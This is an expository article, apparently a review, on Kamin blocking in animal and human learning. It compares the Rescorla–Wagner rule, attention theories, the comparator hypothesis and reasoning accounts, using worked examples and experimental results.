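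This dispute has limited consequences for the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which is a theory of what animals learn and can be right or wrong whatever dopamine does. But it weakens the case that dopamine recordings had found the rule's prediction error in the brain.

### What the rule leaves unexplained

The rule fails most clearly when a reward is smaller than expected. Suppose λ falls from 1 to 0.5 in the compound phase. The error is 0.5 − 0.942 = −0.442, and B, the added cue, ends with a strength of −0.221, so it should come to signal less food. But in experiments by Haselgrove and colleagues, omitting an expected second delivery of food restored ordinary learning about the added cue. Dudhabhate and Costa note that a change in the kind of reward can also do this, and the rule gives no error when the amount stays the same.

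Kamin's extra shock raises a related problem. Under the rule, two shocks can count as one larger outcome, with a higher λ. Untrained rats should then have learned faster with two shocks than with one, but they did not.

Another difficulty is the assumption that a compound is the sum of its parts. Under this assumption, Soto explains, all the strength of A carries over to AB, so adding a new light with no strength of its own should leave the rat's fear unchanged. But Kamin's rats became slightly less afraid when the light was first added to the noise. If only part of the strength carries over, some prediction error returns and Kamin blocking weakens. Soto argues that this may be why Maes and colleagues so often failed to find the effect, and grants that the original rule cannot account for their failures.

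The rule also fails for Kamin's noise-trained rats that alternated between the compound with shock and the noise without shock. Under the rule, each noise trial weakens A and makes the next shock more surprising, so B's strength should reach 0.32 after four compound trials and 0.48 after six, but the rats learned nothing about the light. A smaller β for trials without the outcome, which Fixman and colleagues allow in their software, would slow the predicted learning, but B would still eventually gain strength.

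The rule also cannot change the strength of an absent cue, so it predicts that training with A alone after the compound phase will not affect B. And it treats the loss of a response as the loss of the association. In animals, as Qiao points out, a response that has disappeared after trials without the outcome can return with time, or when the animal goes back to the place where it first learned. The rule cannot produce this recovery, because it keeps no record of the earlier learning once V has returned to 0.

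Finally, the rule keeps α constant, so it can't explain *latent inhibition*, in which an animal learns slowly about a cue it has already met many times with no outcome. Under the rule, those early trials have no effect, because nothing was predicted and nothing happened. Rodríguez and colleagues found that ordinary compound trials also slow later learning about the added cue, but the rule predicts that B finishes at 0.529 after the outcome doubles, with or without those trials.

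Pearce and Hall distinguish theories that explain a failure to learn by a loss of effectiveness in the outcome from those that explain it by a loss of effectiveness in the cue. Kamin's final explanation and the Rescorla–Wagner rule belong to the first group. Latent inhibition and the slower learning after ordinary compound trials look more like changes in the cue.

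## Attention and retrieval as rival explanations

The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives each cue a fixed learning rate and assumes that an animal's behavior shows what it has learned. In attention theories, the learning rate can change, and the animal learns little about B because it has stopped attending to B. In retrieval theories, the animal learns about B but does not show this learning in its behavior at the test.

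### Two opposite rules for attention

In the two main attention theories, a cue's learning rate, α, changes with experience. Psychologists call this rate the cue's *associability* and usually treat it as how much attention the animal gives the cue.

Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals attend to the best predictor available. After each trial, attention to a cue X changes in one of two directions:

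α_X rises if |λ − V_X| < |λ − V_rest|

α_X falls if |λ − V_X| ≥ |λ − V_rest|

V_rest is the combined strength of the other cues present, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. A tie lowers attention, so a cue that predicts no better than its partner loses out. The strength of X changes by

ΔV_X = α_X(λ − V_X).

The bracket contains only the strength of X, as in the older formulas of Hull and of Bush and Mosteller. Because the cues do not share an error term, changes in attention alone must explain Kamin blocking.

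Suppose again that A has a strength of 0.942 after eight trials and that B starts with a learning rate of 0.3. On the first AB+ trial B's own error is 1, so B gains 0.3, as much as a control cue would and about 17 times what it would gain under the Rescorla–Wagner rule. But A's prediction was off by only 0.058 and B's by 1, so attention to B falls and the animal learns less about it on later trials. Mackintosh's rule specifies only that attention falls. The software by Fixman and colleagues uses a later version, by Mike Le Pelley, that also specifies by how much.

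Pearce and Hall (1980), in *A Model for Pavlovian Learning*, argued almost the reverse. An animal that already knows what follows a cue has nothing more to learn about it, so it should save its attention for cues with surprising consequences. Their rule is

α_X on this trial = |λ − ΣV| on the previous trial,

ΔV_X = S_X α_X λ,

where S_X is a constant that depends on the intensity of the cue. The sum over all the cues is back, but it now sets how much attention the cue gets on the next trial. The outcome never loses its power to produce learning, however well the animal expects it. In Kamin's design, B is new on the first compound trial and the animal learns about it normally. The shock at the end of that trial is no surprise, so attention to B is close to zero on the next.

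The theories agree about Kamin's basic result but disagree about how much attention animals pay to good predictors. Suppose a rat hears a tone before a weak shock until it fully expects the shock, and the shock then becomes strong. If λ is 0.4 for the weak shock and 1 for the strong one, the tone has a strength of 0.4 when the shock changes. Under Mackintosh's rule, attention to the tone has risen because no other cue predicts the shock, so the rat should learn quickly about the strong shock. Under the Pearce–Hall rule, attention has fallen to |0.4 − 0.4| = 0, so the rat should learn nothing from the first strong shock, after which attention rises to |1 − 0.4| = 0.6.

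Hall and Pearce published this experiment in 1979. When the shock became stronger, rats that had heard the tone before weak shocks learned more slowly than rats whose weak shocks had followed a light.

The Pearce–Hall rule also implies that a few tones without shock should help the rat learn that the tone means a strong shock, because the surprise of the missing shock raises attention to |0 − 0.4| = 0.4. Mackintosh's rule implies the opposite, since on those trials the tone is a worse predictor than the other cues in the chamber. When Hall and Pearce presented the tone twice without shock just before the second phase, the rats learned as readily as the controls.

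Other evidence favours Mackintosh. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* (Sosa and Treviño, 2026) reports that cues that reliably precede important outcomes tend to attract more attention and poor predictors tend to lose it, although animals sometimes turn towards cues with uncertain outcomes. One measure of attention is how much an animal orients towards a cue. Untrained rats reared up or touched the bulb when a light came on. They did so less as the light came on repeatedly by itself, and more when food followed it. This measure is imperfect, since an animal may turn towards a cue for food simply because it wants the food.

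### What one surprising shock does

In 1977, Mackintosh, Bygrave and Picton ran a version of the experiment Kamin had suggested. They used an extra shock to test whether a surprise affects learning on the same trial or on the next. Pearce and Hall describe the experiment in detail.

Six groups of rats had four trials in which a shock followed a light. The experimenters then added a tone to the light for one trial in two groups and two trials in the other four. On some of these trials, a second shock came ten seconds after the first.

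When rats received a single compound trial, an extra shock on that trial did not make them more afraid of the tone. When they received two, an extra shock on the first trial made them more afraid of the tone, but an extra shock on the second made no difference. The surprise therefore affected learning on the following trial, as both attention theories require. The Rescorla–Wagner rule instead predicts that an extra shock that raises λ will produce more learning on the same trial. So does Kamin's guess that a surprising shock makes the animal search its memory of the last few moments.

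Mackintosh had also measured how much rats learn on the first compound trial. Rats already trained with A learned a small amount about B from one AB+ trial, and further compound trials added nothing. Rats without the earlier training learned the same amount from one compound trial. Pearce and Hall took this as evidence against the central assumption of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, because a fully predicted shock had produced as much learning as a surprising one.

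A defender of the rule could reply that adding a new cue makes rats slightly less certain of the shock, as Kamin's 153 rats showed. This would restore some learning about B, but hardly all of it. A better reply may be that one trial produced little learning in either group, so a difference between them would have been hard to detect.

Attention theories also have trouble explaining why two new cues can overshadow each other after a single compound trial, before attention to either can change. Pearce and Hall conceded that none of the formal theories they considered, including their own, predicts this one-trial overshadowing.

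Unblocking by omission is harder to explain with the error rule. Dickinson, Hall and Mackintosh (1976) trained rats to expect two shocks, eight seconds apart, after cue A. Rats that still received both shocks after AB showed Kamin blocking, while rats that received only the first shock learned to fear B. As with omitted food, the Rescorla–Wagner rule wrongly predicts a negative strength for B.

In Pearce and Hall's explanation, the missing second shock keeps the rats' attention on B, and they then connect B with the shock that still occurs. The rats should also connect B with the absence of the second shock, which would make them less afraid. Pearce and Hall assumed that the first connection has the stronger effect because the remaining shock comes so soon after B. This is plausible, but it does not follow from their equations.

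### Learning about a blocked cue later on

If animals have stopped attending to B, they should be slow to learn about it when it later becomes useful. The Mackintosh and Pearce-Hall theories both predict this, and Rodríguez and colleagues found it in rats. *The influence of blocking on overt attention and associability in human learning* (Beesley and Le Pelley, 2011) reports something similar in people. Eye tracking showed that volunteers looked less at blocked cues than at control cues, and they later learned more slowly about the blocked cues.

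In *Blocking in Rabbit Eyeblink Conditioning Is Not Due to Learned Inattention*, however, Allen, Padilla and Gluck (2002) rejected the attention account for rabbits learning to blink at a signal. They took their results as indirect support for error correction.

Attention to a cue may also fall simply because the cue has become familiar, whatever it predicts. Jones and Pearce (2014), in *The fate of redundant cues*, describe experiments in which Jones and Haselgrove gave rats A+ and AB+ trials and then measured attention to each cue. The rats attended more to B than to A, although A was the better predictor. But A had appeared on more trials, and the difference disappeared when both cues appeared equally often. A test of either theory therefore has to control for familiarity.

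### The comparator hypothesis

Ralph Miller and Louis Matzel proposed in the 1980s that rats in Kamin's experiment learn about B but do not act on what they know. In their comparator hypothesis, the animal learns about each cue in a compound without the cues competing, and also learns that the cues go together. When B later appears alone, it reminds the animal of A. The animal then compares how well the two cues signal the outcome, and responds to B only to the extent that B is a good signal relative to A. *Selectivity in associative learning*, which sorts explanations of Kamin blocking by mental process, places this comparison in memory retrieval at the time of the test.

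In a simple subtractive version,

response to B = V_B − k × (link between B and A) × V_A,

where k sets how much the comparison matters. Suppose B has a strength of 0.6 after compound training, whether or not the animal knew A beforehand. Let k be 0.6 and the link between the cues be 1. If earlier training has brought A to 0.9, the response to B is 0.6 − 0.54 = 0.06. In the control group, the partner cue has been through compound training only and also has a strength of 0.6, so the response is 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.24. The control cue gets four times the response, although both groups have learned equally much about their test cue.

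A retrieval explanation would change how to interpret the dopamine recordings in monkeys. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* raises the possibility that the neurons responded weakly to the blocked picture because of a comparison made at the test. In that case, the monkeys could have known that juice followed the picture.

### Taking away cue A's strength

The equation predicts a result that the Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot. After compound training, the experimenter can present A without the outcome until the animal stops responding to it, a procedure called *extinction*. V_A then falls to 0, and the response to B should rise from 0.06 to 0.6, even though the animal has had no further trials with B.

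*Recovery from blocking achieved by extinguishing the blocking CS* (1999) reports four experiments on this prediction. The experimenters measured fear by how much a cue suppressed rats' licking. Some rats had A+ and AB+ trials in a single phase, and others had them in the usual two phases. After 200 extinction trials with A, fear of B recovered in the single-phase rats but not in the two-phase rats. After 800 trials, it recovered in the two-phase rats too. Fear recovered only for the cue that had been trained with the extinguished cue, so a general increase in fear does not explain the result.

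*Blocking as a retrieval failure* describes an earlier attempt to recover a hidden memory, again using licking as the measure. After compound training, the experimenters briefly exposed the rats to the shock, the blocked light or the apparatus. They interpreted the effects of these reminders as the reactivation of an association between light and shock that the rats already had.

Experiments with food have not shown this recovery. In seven experiments with hungry rats, extinguishing one cue of a compound either reduced responding to its blocked or overshadowed partner or left it unchanged. Dopson, Pearce and Haselgrove (2009), in *Failure of retrospective revaluation to influence blocking*, also found no recovery. *The hide-and-seek of retrospective revaluation* (2011) reports that recovery in people depends on the context. Recovery therefore occurs in some experiments but is not dependable,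 and the comparator hypothesis does not explain why undoing the effect of a much shorter training phase should take 800 trials.

Even a reliable recovery would not prove that the rats had known about B all along. They might have learned about B during the extinction trials, even though B was absent. Once A no longer led to shock, a rat could in effect conclude that B must have caused the earlier shocks. Theorists call this *retrospective revaluation*, and some learning theories now allow it by letting the strength of an absent cue change.

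Denniston, Savastano and colleagues (2003) asked whether a cue that rats do not respond to can still affect other learning. They used overshadowed cues, which the comparator hypothesis says fail to produce a response for the same reason as blocked cues. A cue that predicts shock can normally make rats fear a new cue paired with it, and can block learning about a new cue when the two are presented together before shock. The overshadowed cue did neither until the experimenters extinguished the cue it had been trained with, after which it did both. The association therefore seems to have been unavailable for other learning as well as for behavior, whereas a simple comparison at the moment of response would affect only behavior. Denniston and colleagues discussed an extended comparator hypothesis that could accommodate this result.

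Another result contradicts the simple equation. In *When more is less*, Pineño, Urushihara and Miller gave rats extra training with A after the compound phase, and Kamin blocking became weaker. According to the equation, a higher V_A should reduce the response to B further.

### The redundancy effect

Most experiments compare a blocked cue with a control cue that is a useful predictor. Pearce, Dopson, Haselgrove and Esber instead compared two kinds of useless cue. They gave rats and pigeons four types of trial in mixed order: A+, AB+, CX+ and DX−. B is the blocked cue. X is uninformative because it appears on both rewarded and unrewarded trials, while C and D predict whether the trial is rewarded. The animals responded more to B than to X, which researchers call the *redundancy effect*.

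The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts the opposite. With enough training, the strength of A reaches 1, so the strength of B ends at 0. For the other two compounds, the strengths of C and X must add up to 1 and those of D and X to 0. If all the cues are equally salient and start at 0, the strengths settle at 2/3 for C, 1/3 for X and −1/3 for D.

Jones and Pearce repeated the experiment with 24 rats and sucrose as the reward. They gave twice as many AB+ trials as trials of any other type, so that the rats encountered B and X equally often. Two rats stopped responding, leaving 22. In the first test, the order of the cues did not match the rule.

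| Cue tested | Training | Predicted strength | Rats' responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | CX+ | 0.67 | Highest |
| X | CX+ and DX− | 0.33 | Lowest |
| B | AB+, mixed with A+ | 0 | Between the two |

Jones and Pearce found a clear difference between B and X in this test (p = 0.002) but none in a second test. The difference was still significant when they averaged the two tests. The effect is therefore not large in this experiment, but any advantage for B is a problem for the rule.

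The rule can briefly give B more strength than X if the animal is still learning about A and learns faster from unrewarded trials than from rewarded ones. The rats had already had 360 rewarded trials with A, so the first condition is doubtful. Jones and Pearce tested the second condition with three new groups of 16 rats. The first group had A+ and AB+ trials, the second had CX+ and DX− trials, and the third had CX and DX trials, with a random half of each rewarded.

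The third group responded more to X than the second group did. The Rescorla–Wagner rule can explain this only if rats learn faster from rewarded trials than from unrewarded ones, because with equal rates it gives X an average strength of 1/3 in both groups. But the first group also responded more to its blocked cue than the second group did to X, and the rule can explain that only if rats learn faster from unrewarded trials, so no choice of learning rates gives both results.

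If cues don't compete, the redundancy effect is easy to explain, because reward followed B every time and X only half the time. The comparator hypothesis explains it this way. It also correctly predicts more responding to C than to B, because C's partner X is a weaker signal than B's partner A. To test this explanation, Jones and Pearce presented X with sucrose and A without it, to make X the stronger signal. The rats should then have responded more to B than to C, but they still responded more to C. However, they had only 56 unrewarded trials with A, which may not have been a fair test if recovery can take 800.

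The frequency of reward cannot be the whole explanation either. Uengoer, Lotz and Pearce told people which foods had given a patient a stomach ache. One blocked food was part of a compound that led to a stomach ache only half the time. People still rated it above the uninformative food, and about level with an ordinary blocked food. Something about appearing in both halves of a discrimination seems especially damaging to a cue.

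If animals lose more attention to X than to B, Mackintosh's theory could explain the redundancy effect, since it has no shared error to hold B near zero. But it is unclear from the theory how attention to X should change, because X appears with good predictors of both reward and its absence. The Pearce–Hall theory does worse because it still adds the cues together. Le Pelley's hybrid theory also does worse. Its learning rate is the product of a Mackintosh term and a Pearce–Hall term, but learning still depends on the shared error.

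### Beyond a pure error rule

Latent inhibition, the slower learning about a cue that has already appeared repeatedly without an outcome, shows why even a theory that keeps the shared error needs a changing learning rate. Attention to such a cue falls in Mackintosh's theory because the cue predicts no better than its surroundings, and in Pearce and Hall's because there is no error.

In fact it falls to zero after one trial in the original Pearce–Hall rule, much faster than in real animals. As Fixman and colleagues explain, a later version with Helen Kaye averages the latest error with the old value:

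new α = γ|λ − ΣV| + (1 − γ) × old α.

A small γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes attention fall gradually. The animal can then stay attentive through one unsurprising trial but lose interest over many.

Allan Wagner's 1978 theory kept the error rule and added another reason for attention to fall. An animal comes to expect the cue itself in a familiar place, so it learns less about the cue. This explains latent inhibition, but not why one surprising shock improves learning on the next trial. To account for that, a theory has to make attention depend on what followed the cue, as the theories of Mackintosh and of Pearce and Hall do.

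In attention theories, the strength of B still doesn't change while B is absent. Changing a rat's attention to B cannot make it more afraid of B after trials with A alone, because attention affects only what the rat learns when B next appears. The comparator hypothesis explains the increase in fear without any new learning about B, which is its main advantage over the error rule in experiments where fear of B recovers.

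## Kamin blocking in people and the role of reasoning

Psychologists developed the theories of prediction error, attention and retrieval to explain animal learning, and none requires deliberate thought. But a person who knows that apples make a patient ill can also try to work out whether beans do. Many psychologists now think that Kamin blocking in people comes largely from such reasoning, and some have looked for similar reasoning in rats.

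### A minefield and a hospital kitchen

In 1984, Anthony Dickinson, David Shanks and John Evenden used a computer game to test for Kamin blocking in people. Players fired shells at tanks crossing a minefield and then judged how effective the shells were. A tank could also hit a mine, so the minefield served as cue A and the shell as cue B. Players who had first watched tanks blow up without shelling gave the shells lower ratings. The result encouraged the view that people learn about causes by the same associative rules as animals.

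Most later experiments have used foods as cues. In a typical one, *Evidence of absence* (Humpston, Evans and colleagues, 2017), volunteers played a hospital inspector looking for the source of food poisoning.

| First phase | Second phase | Food rated at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | AB+ | B |
| None | CD+ | D |
| E− | EF+ | F |

Volunteers rated each food from 1 (completely safe) to 9 (completely dangerous), with 5 meaning uncertain. The size of Kamin blocking is the rating of D minus the rating of B, so ratings of 7 and 4 would give an effect of 3. F is a different kind of comparison cue because its partner, E, was harmless, so F must have caused the poisoning.

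Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) pointed out that in most such experiments people were explicitly trying to learn what predicts what and had plenty of time to think, conditions that favor reasoning.

### The argument that B is harmless

The reasoning account holds that people remember perfectly well that illness followed B. They give B a low rating because of an argument:

1. A alone produces the full effect.
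2. If A and B were both causes, the two together would produce a larger effect.
3. A and B together produce no larger effect than A alone.
4. Therefore, B is not a cause.

The second premise, *additivity*, is sometimes false. For example, two switches may each turn on a lamp, but pressing both does not make it brighter. If foods work like this, B could be harmful even though AB made the patient no worse than A alone did.

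The argument also fails if the outcome is already at its maximum. Suppose A alone causes the worst reaction the doctor can record. Adding B could not raise the reading, so the third premise would be true whether or not B was harmful. Lovibond, Been and colleagues noted in *Forward and backward blocking of causal judgment is enhanced by additivity* (2003) that many laboratory tasks have this problem because the outcome either happens or doesn't.

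Patricia Cheng's theory of causal judgement expresses the same limit as a formula. If p is how often the outcome follows A alone and q is how often it follows AB, then

causal power of B = (q − p) ÷ (1 − p).

If a reaction follows both meals 60 percent of the time, the power of B is 0 ÷ 0.4 = 0, and B is harmless. If the reaction follows both meals every time, the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. Cheng's theory is about how often an outcome occurs, so it applies to the severity of a reaction only by analogy.

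A person who can't complete the argument should be unsure whether B causes the outcome. *Uncertainty and blocking in human causal learning* (Jones, Mitchell and Zaksaite, 2022) describes a version of the reasoning account in which the AB+ trials give people no information about B, and so no reason to call it a cause.

Even then, a careful reasoner would not treat B exactly like a control cue. Suppose each food has an even chance of being harmful, and reactions follow only harmful foods. If two causes together have no greater effect than one, the chance that B is harmful stays at 1/2. A reaction to C and D together means that at least one of them is harmful, which raises the chance for each to 2/3, so the gap between the control cue and B is 1/6. If causes do add up, B must be harmless, and an ordinary reaction to C and D means that exactly one of them is harmful, so the gap is 1/2. On these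 assumptions, a careful reasoner should show weaker Kamin blocking when either premise fails, but should still show some.

### Experiments on the premises

De Houwer, Beckers and Glautier (2002) gave each outcome a verbal label indicating whether it was at its maximum strength. Kamin blocking appeared readily when the label indicated that a stronger outcome was possible, and less readily when it indicated that the outcome was already at its maximum.

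Lovibond and colleagues manipulated additivity by first showing people two other foods that caused an allergic reaction, separately and then together. For half of the people, the pair caused a stronger reaction than either food alone, and for the other half it caused the same reaction. Kamin blocking was larger in the first group, though some remained in the second. However, only the first group had learned that stronger reactions were possible, so the experiment had changed both premises at once.

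Beckers, De Houwer and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome Additivity and Outcome Maximality Influence Cue Competition in Human Causal Learning*, separated the two. In their first experiment, 93 students saw a patient's records, which showed reactions of strength 5 and 10, before any food was mentioned. In the main task, the patient reacted to one food, such as cheese, and then to that food combined with another, such as cheese with nuts. Another pair, such as fish with mushrooms, served as the control compound. Every reaction in this task had strength 5 for one group and 10 for the other.

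The second experiment, with 88 students, tested additivity. One group saw, for example, that eggs and bacon each caused a reaction of strength 5 and that together they caused one of strength 10. The other group saw that the pair caused a reaction of strength 5 and that a separate food, toast, caused one of strength 10. Both groups therefore knew that reactions could be stronger than the strength 5 used throughout the main task. A later experiment with 72 students gave the same lessons about eggs and bacon after the main task.

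The table converts the F values that Beckers and colleagues reported into standard deviations of the difference between people's control and blocked ratings.

| What people saw | Does the argument work? | Size of Kamin blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate reactions in the main task | Yes | 1.29 |
| The strongest reactions in the main task | No | 0.39 |
| Causes add up (shown before) | Yes | 2.19 |
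| Causes do not add up (shown before) | No | 0.30 |
| Causes add up (shown after) | Yes | 1.19 |
| Causes do not add up (shown after) | No | 0.66 |

The blocking effect was larger in every case where the argument works. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts the opposite for the first two rows. Under this rule, a stronger outcome increases the strength of every cue in proportion, so the gap between the control cue and B should be largest when the reactions are strongest.

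The rule cannot explain the other four rows, because eggs and bacon do not appear in the main task and their strengths cannot affect learning about nuts. Livesey and Boakes suggested an associative explanation in 2004. If eggs with bacon do not behave like the sum of their parts, people may start to treat every pair of foods as a new cue, separate from the foods in it. What they know about cheese would then not affect what they learn about cheese with nuts, and Kamin blocking would disappear. In support of this, they showed that the effect of additivity training depended on factors such as how far apart the cues were on the screen.

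But this explanation requires the lesson to come first. Some people learned about eggs and bacon only after the trials with cheese and nuts, and the lesson still changed their ratings. The change was smaller than when the lesson came first, perhaps because some people had already made up their minds.

Another experiment, with 96 students, included a case where additivity should be irrelevant. If AB causes a reaction and A later turns out to be harmless, B must be the cause whether or not the effects of causes add up. The ratings of B rose as expected, and the lesson about additivity made no detectable difference. The lesson did affect the ratings when A later caused a reaction, an order of trials called backward blocking. An associative theory that explains both revisions by one mechanism would not predict that the lesson affects only one of them.

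People might be doing something simpler than full causal reasoning. They might notice that when two foods have the same effect separately as they do together, both are harmful, and then apply this rule to cheese and nuts. Beckers and colleagues admit that this could explain the results on additivity, but it doesn't explain the first experiment, in which people saw no foods during the preliminary phase.

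*Backward and forward blocking in human electrodermal conditioning* (2002) reports that blocking measured by skin conductance depends on additivity, similar to blocking measured by people's ratings. Skin conductance rises when people sweat in anticipation of a shock.

### The same tests with rats

In *Reasoning Rats*, Beckers, Miller and colleagues (2006) gave rats the same kinds of lesson. In each of three experiments, they divided 72 thirsty rats into six groups of 12 and measured fear by how much a cue suppressed lever pressing for water.

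In the first experiment, rats in one condition received the same 0.7-milliampere shock after cue C, after cue D and after the two together. Rats in the other two conditions received as many shocks, but with combinations of cues that gave no information about additivity. In each condition, experimental rats next had 12 A+ trials while control rats had 12 shocks signalled by another sound, and then all the rats had four AB+ trials. Kamin blocking was large in the two conditions with uninformative pretraining (d = 1.53 and 2.48, where d is the difference between experimental and control rats in standard deviations), but absent in rats that had learned that cues do not add up (d = −0.07).

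The second experiment tested whether pretraining could instead increase Kamin blocking. The A+ phase had only four trials, which normally produces little blocking, and some rats first learned that C and D together meant a stronger shock than either alone. This pretraining did not reliably increase blocking. Beckers and colleagues suggest that rats may assume additivity by default, so confirming it changes little. Overexpectation fits this idea, since animals that have learned about two cues separately seem to expect a larger outcome from the pair. But the experiment may also have been too small to detect an increase.

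The third experiment tested whether blocking in rats depends on the training shock being weaker than the strongest shock they had felt. The rats first received unsignaled shocks of two strengths, in chambers darkened and scented with mint to distinguish this phase from the later training. They then received four A+ trials and four AB+ trials. Kamin blocking was clear in the two conditions trained with the weaker of the two shocks (d = 1.39 and 1.38) and absent in the condition trained with the stronger (d = 0.01). One of the weaker-shock conditions used 0.75 milliamperes, the same as the stronger-shock condition, so the difference depended on whether the rats had previously felt a stronger shock.

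Livesey and Boakes's explanation does not work well here either. If rats had learned to treat AB as a single new cue, the control rats in that condition should have shown less fear of B alone, but they feared it as much as the other control rats did. *Reasoning Rats* does not claim that rats go through the argument in words, only that something in their learning is sensitive to the conditions the argument requires. The groups were small, and the interpretation is still open to dispute. *Is reasoning in rats really unreasonable?* (2011) revisits the associative explanations.

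### Additive and non-additive versions online

Ongchoco, Castiello and Corlett (2023), in *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations*, compared the two versions of the allergy task in three online experiments with 200 people each. In the additive version, people first learned that one food caused a small reaction, another a medium one, and the two together a strong one. In the non-additive version, the foods caused the same small reaction whether eaten separately or together. People did one version in the first experiment and both versions in the other two. The table shows how often people predicted a reaction to each food at the end.

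| Experiment | Version | Blocked cue | Control cue | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Additive | 51% | 59% | 0.22 |
| 1 | Non-additive | 59% | 62% | 0.08 |
| 2 | Additive | 44% | 82% | 0.77 |
| 2 | Non-additive | 51% | 87% | 0.76 |
| 3 | Additive | 46% | 84% | 0.78 |
| 3 | Non-additive | 46% | 87% | 0.90 |

The effect in the first experiment was small across both versions (d = 0.15) and not statistically significant in the non-additive version. One likely reason is that people had learned little about the control cue. They predicted a reaction to it only about 60 percent of the time, which left little room for a lower response to the blocked cue. The later experiments recruited people through a different website and included more meals without a reaction. Responses to the control cue were much higher, and the overall effect rose to 0.91 and 0.99.

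The control cue makes even these large effects hard to interpret. Its partner had earlier caused no reaction, so people could conclude that the control cue was harmful, as with F in the hospital task, without assuming anything about additivity. In the non-additive version, predictions for the blocked cue were close to 50 percent, as one would expect if people could not tell whether it was harmful. People in the additive version had enough information to conclude that the blocked cue was harmless, but they still predicted a reaction nearly half the time.

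Additivity training had much less effect in these three experiments than in those by Beckers and colleagues. Responses to the blocked cue did not differ significantly between the versions in any of the three (p = 0.136, 0.056 and 0.924). In the last two, people may have carried assumptions over from one version to the other.

Ongchoco and colleagues mainly studied why some people see a purpose in random events, such as a power cut that comes before a pay rise. In the last two experiments combined, people with this tendency showed weaker Kamin blocking in the non-additive version (p = 0.003), while blocking in the additive version explained no further variation in the tendency (p = 0.162). They concluded that the non-additive version depends on associations and the additive version on reasoning, and that the two processes coexist.

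The correlations suggest that the two versions measure partly different things, but do not show that people solved the non-additive version without reasoning. Humpston and colleagues also found no relation between Kamin blocking and delusion-like beliefs or unusual experiences in 102 volunteers, but did not measure belief in the purpose of random events.

### The associative reply

Defenders of associative learning can point out that some Kamin blocking remains even when the reasoning thought to produce it does not apply. People who had just seen that the effects of causes do not add up still rated the blocked food below the control foods. Beckers and colleagues, who favour the reasoning account, thought the best explanation was a loss of attention to B during the AB+ trials. They noted that this remaining blocking did not appear when the A+ trials came last, since people could not then have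 learned to ignore B during the AB+ trials.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. A reasoner who cannot rule B out should still rate it below a control cue, with a gap about a third as large as when the argument works, according to the earlier calculation. In the first two experiments by Beckers and colleagues, the gap was about 30 percent and 14 percent as large, so attention is not needed to explain it. When people learned about additivity only afterwards, the figure was 55 percent, which might reflect attention or a failure to reconsider. The group with the A+ trials last contained only 24 people, too few to rule out a small effect.

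Better evidence for associations comes from tasks where Kamin blocking contradicts what people know about causes. Two possible causes of an illness compete to explain it, but two symptoms do not. A rash may be a sign of an infection even if a fever is already a reliable one. *Contrasting associative and statistical theories of contingency judgments* reports seven experiments in which people learned about causes and effects in different orders. When two cues came before one outcome, the stronger cue lowered ratings of the weaker one whether the cues were causes or effects. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts this because it does not distinguish causes from effects.

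When one cue came before two outcomes, the effect at first disappeared, again as the rule predicts. But it returned in a sixth experiment, in which people watched the events without predicting each outcome. The rule cannot explain this, because the outcomes do not share a prediction. Other experimenters have found that Kamin blocking does depend on whether people think of the cues as causes or effects.

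If Kamin blocking in people depends on reasoning, a demanding second task should disrupt it, whereas an automatic process should continue. Several experiments have found that such a task greatly reduces blocking, even though people still learn the simple relations between foods and reactions. This reduction favours reasoning, although an associative theorist can attribute any blocking that remains to an automatic process.

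What people say and ask also supports the reasoning account. According to Beckers and colleagues, Kamin blocking seems to occur only in people who can afterwards describe a suitable line of reasoning. When people can ask for more information, they prefer to learn about the cues that would most help them work out what causes what. They also change their ratings if an experimenter tells them after training whether another cause was present. The first finding is the least convincing because people could work out a justification after giving their ratings. The last is harder for an associative theory to explain because the experimenter's statement is not another training trial.

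Schmidt and De Houwer asked whether Kamin blocking occurs when people are not trying to learn which events go together. In their experiments, it appeared only when people were learning on purpose. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that blocking follows automatically from how associations form.

### Mixed accounts

Few researchers now attribute everything to one process, but accounts that combine association and reasoning give them different roles. *Reasoning Rats* proposes that association may be very simple, linking whatever occurs together as long as the animal attends to it. An inferential process then uses these links to decide how to respond. On this view, associations do not compete, and the selectivity that Rescorla and Wagner built into learning comes from inference. Ongchoco and colleagues instead keep prediction error as the basis of an associative system that may run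 in parallel with reasoning.

In the laboratory where Beckers and colleagues tested their rats, 12 A+ trials produced strong Kamin blocking, eight produced a weak effect and four almost none. This gradual growth fits the Rescorla–Wagner rule, whereas someone reasoning through the argument needs only enough trials to be confident that A is a cause. But four A+ trials were enough for blocking when the rats had already felt a stronger shock, so the number of trials cannot be the only factor.

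A mixed account can also allow for differences between people. Rossi-Goldthorpe, Silverstein and colleagues (2024), in *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents*, fitted a learning model to 452 people doing the allergy task. One number in the model sets how a person combines the effects of two foods, ranging from adding them to using only the larger one. Another sets what the person learns about the added food from a reaction to the pair. At one extreme the person learns that it causes reactions, and at the other that it prevents them or is harmless. The model estimates additivity for each person, whereas the Rescorla–Wagner rule assumes it for everyone.

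## When Kamin blocking appears and when it does not

In most of the experiments so far, the A+ trials came before the AB+ trials. The rival theories make largely the same predictions for that order, but different ones for when an experimenter mixes the two kinds of trial or reverses the phases. Whether Kamin blocking appears may also depend on the choice of cues, which researchers dispute because of a series of failed experiments.

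### The same trials in a different order

Suppose an animal has eight A+ trials and eight AB+ trials, with the learning rate of 0.3 used earlier and an outcome worth 1. In Kamin's order, with all the A+ trials first, the Rescorla–Wagner rule leaves B with a strength of 0.029. If the trials alternate instead, starting with A+, A has a strength of only 0.3 when B first appears. The error is then 0.7, so A and B each gain 0.21. In the second cycle, the A+ trial raises A to 0.657, the combined prediction for AB is 0.867, and B gains another 0.04 to reach 0.25.

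B's strength gets no higher than this. The third A+ trial raises A to 0.788, so the compound now predicts 1.038, slightly more than the actual outcome. The error is negative, and both cues lose strength. A recovers on the next A+ trial, but B is never trained alone, so it does not. The same small overexpectation recurs in every later cycle and gradually removes what B had gained.

| AB+ trials so far | Strength of B, alternating trials | Strength of the control cue | Proportion blocked |
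|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 56% |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 75% |
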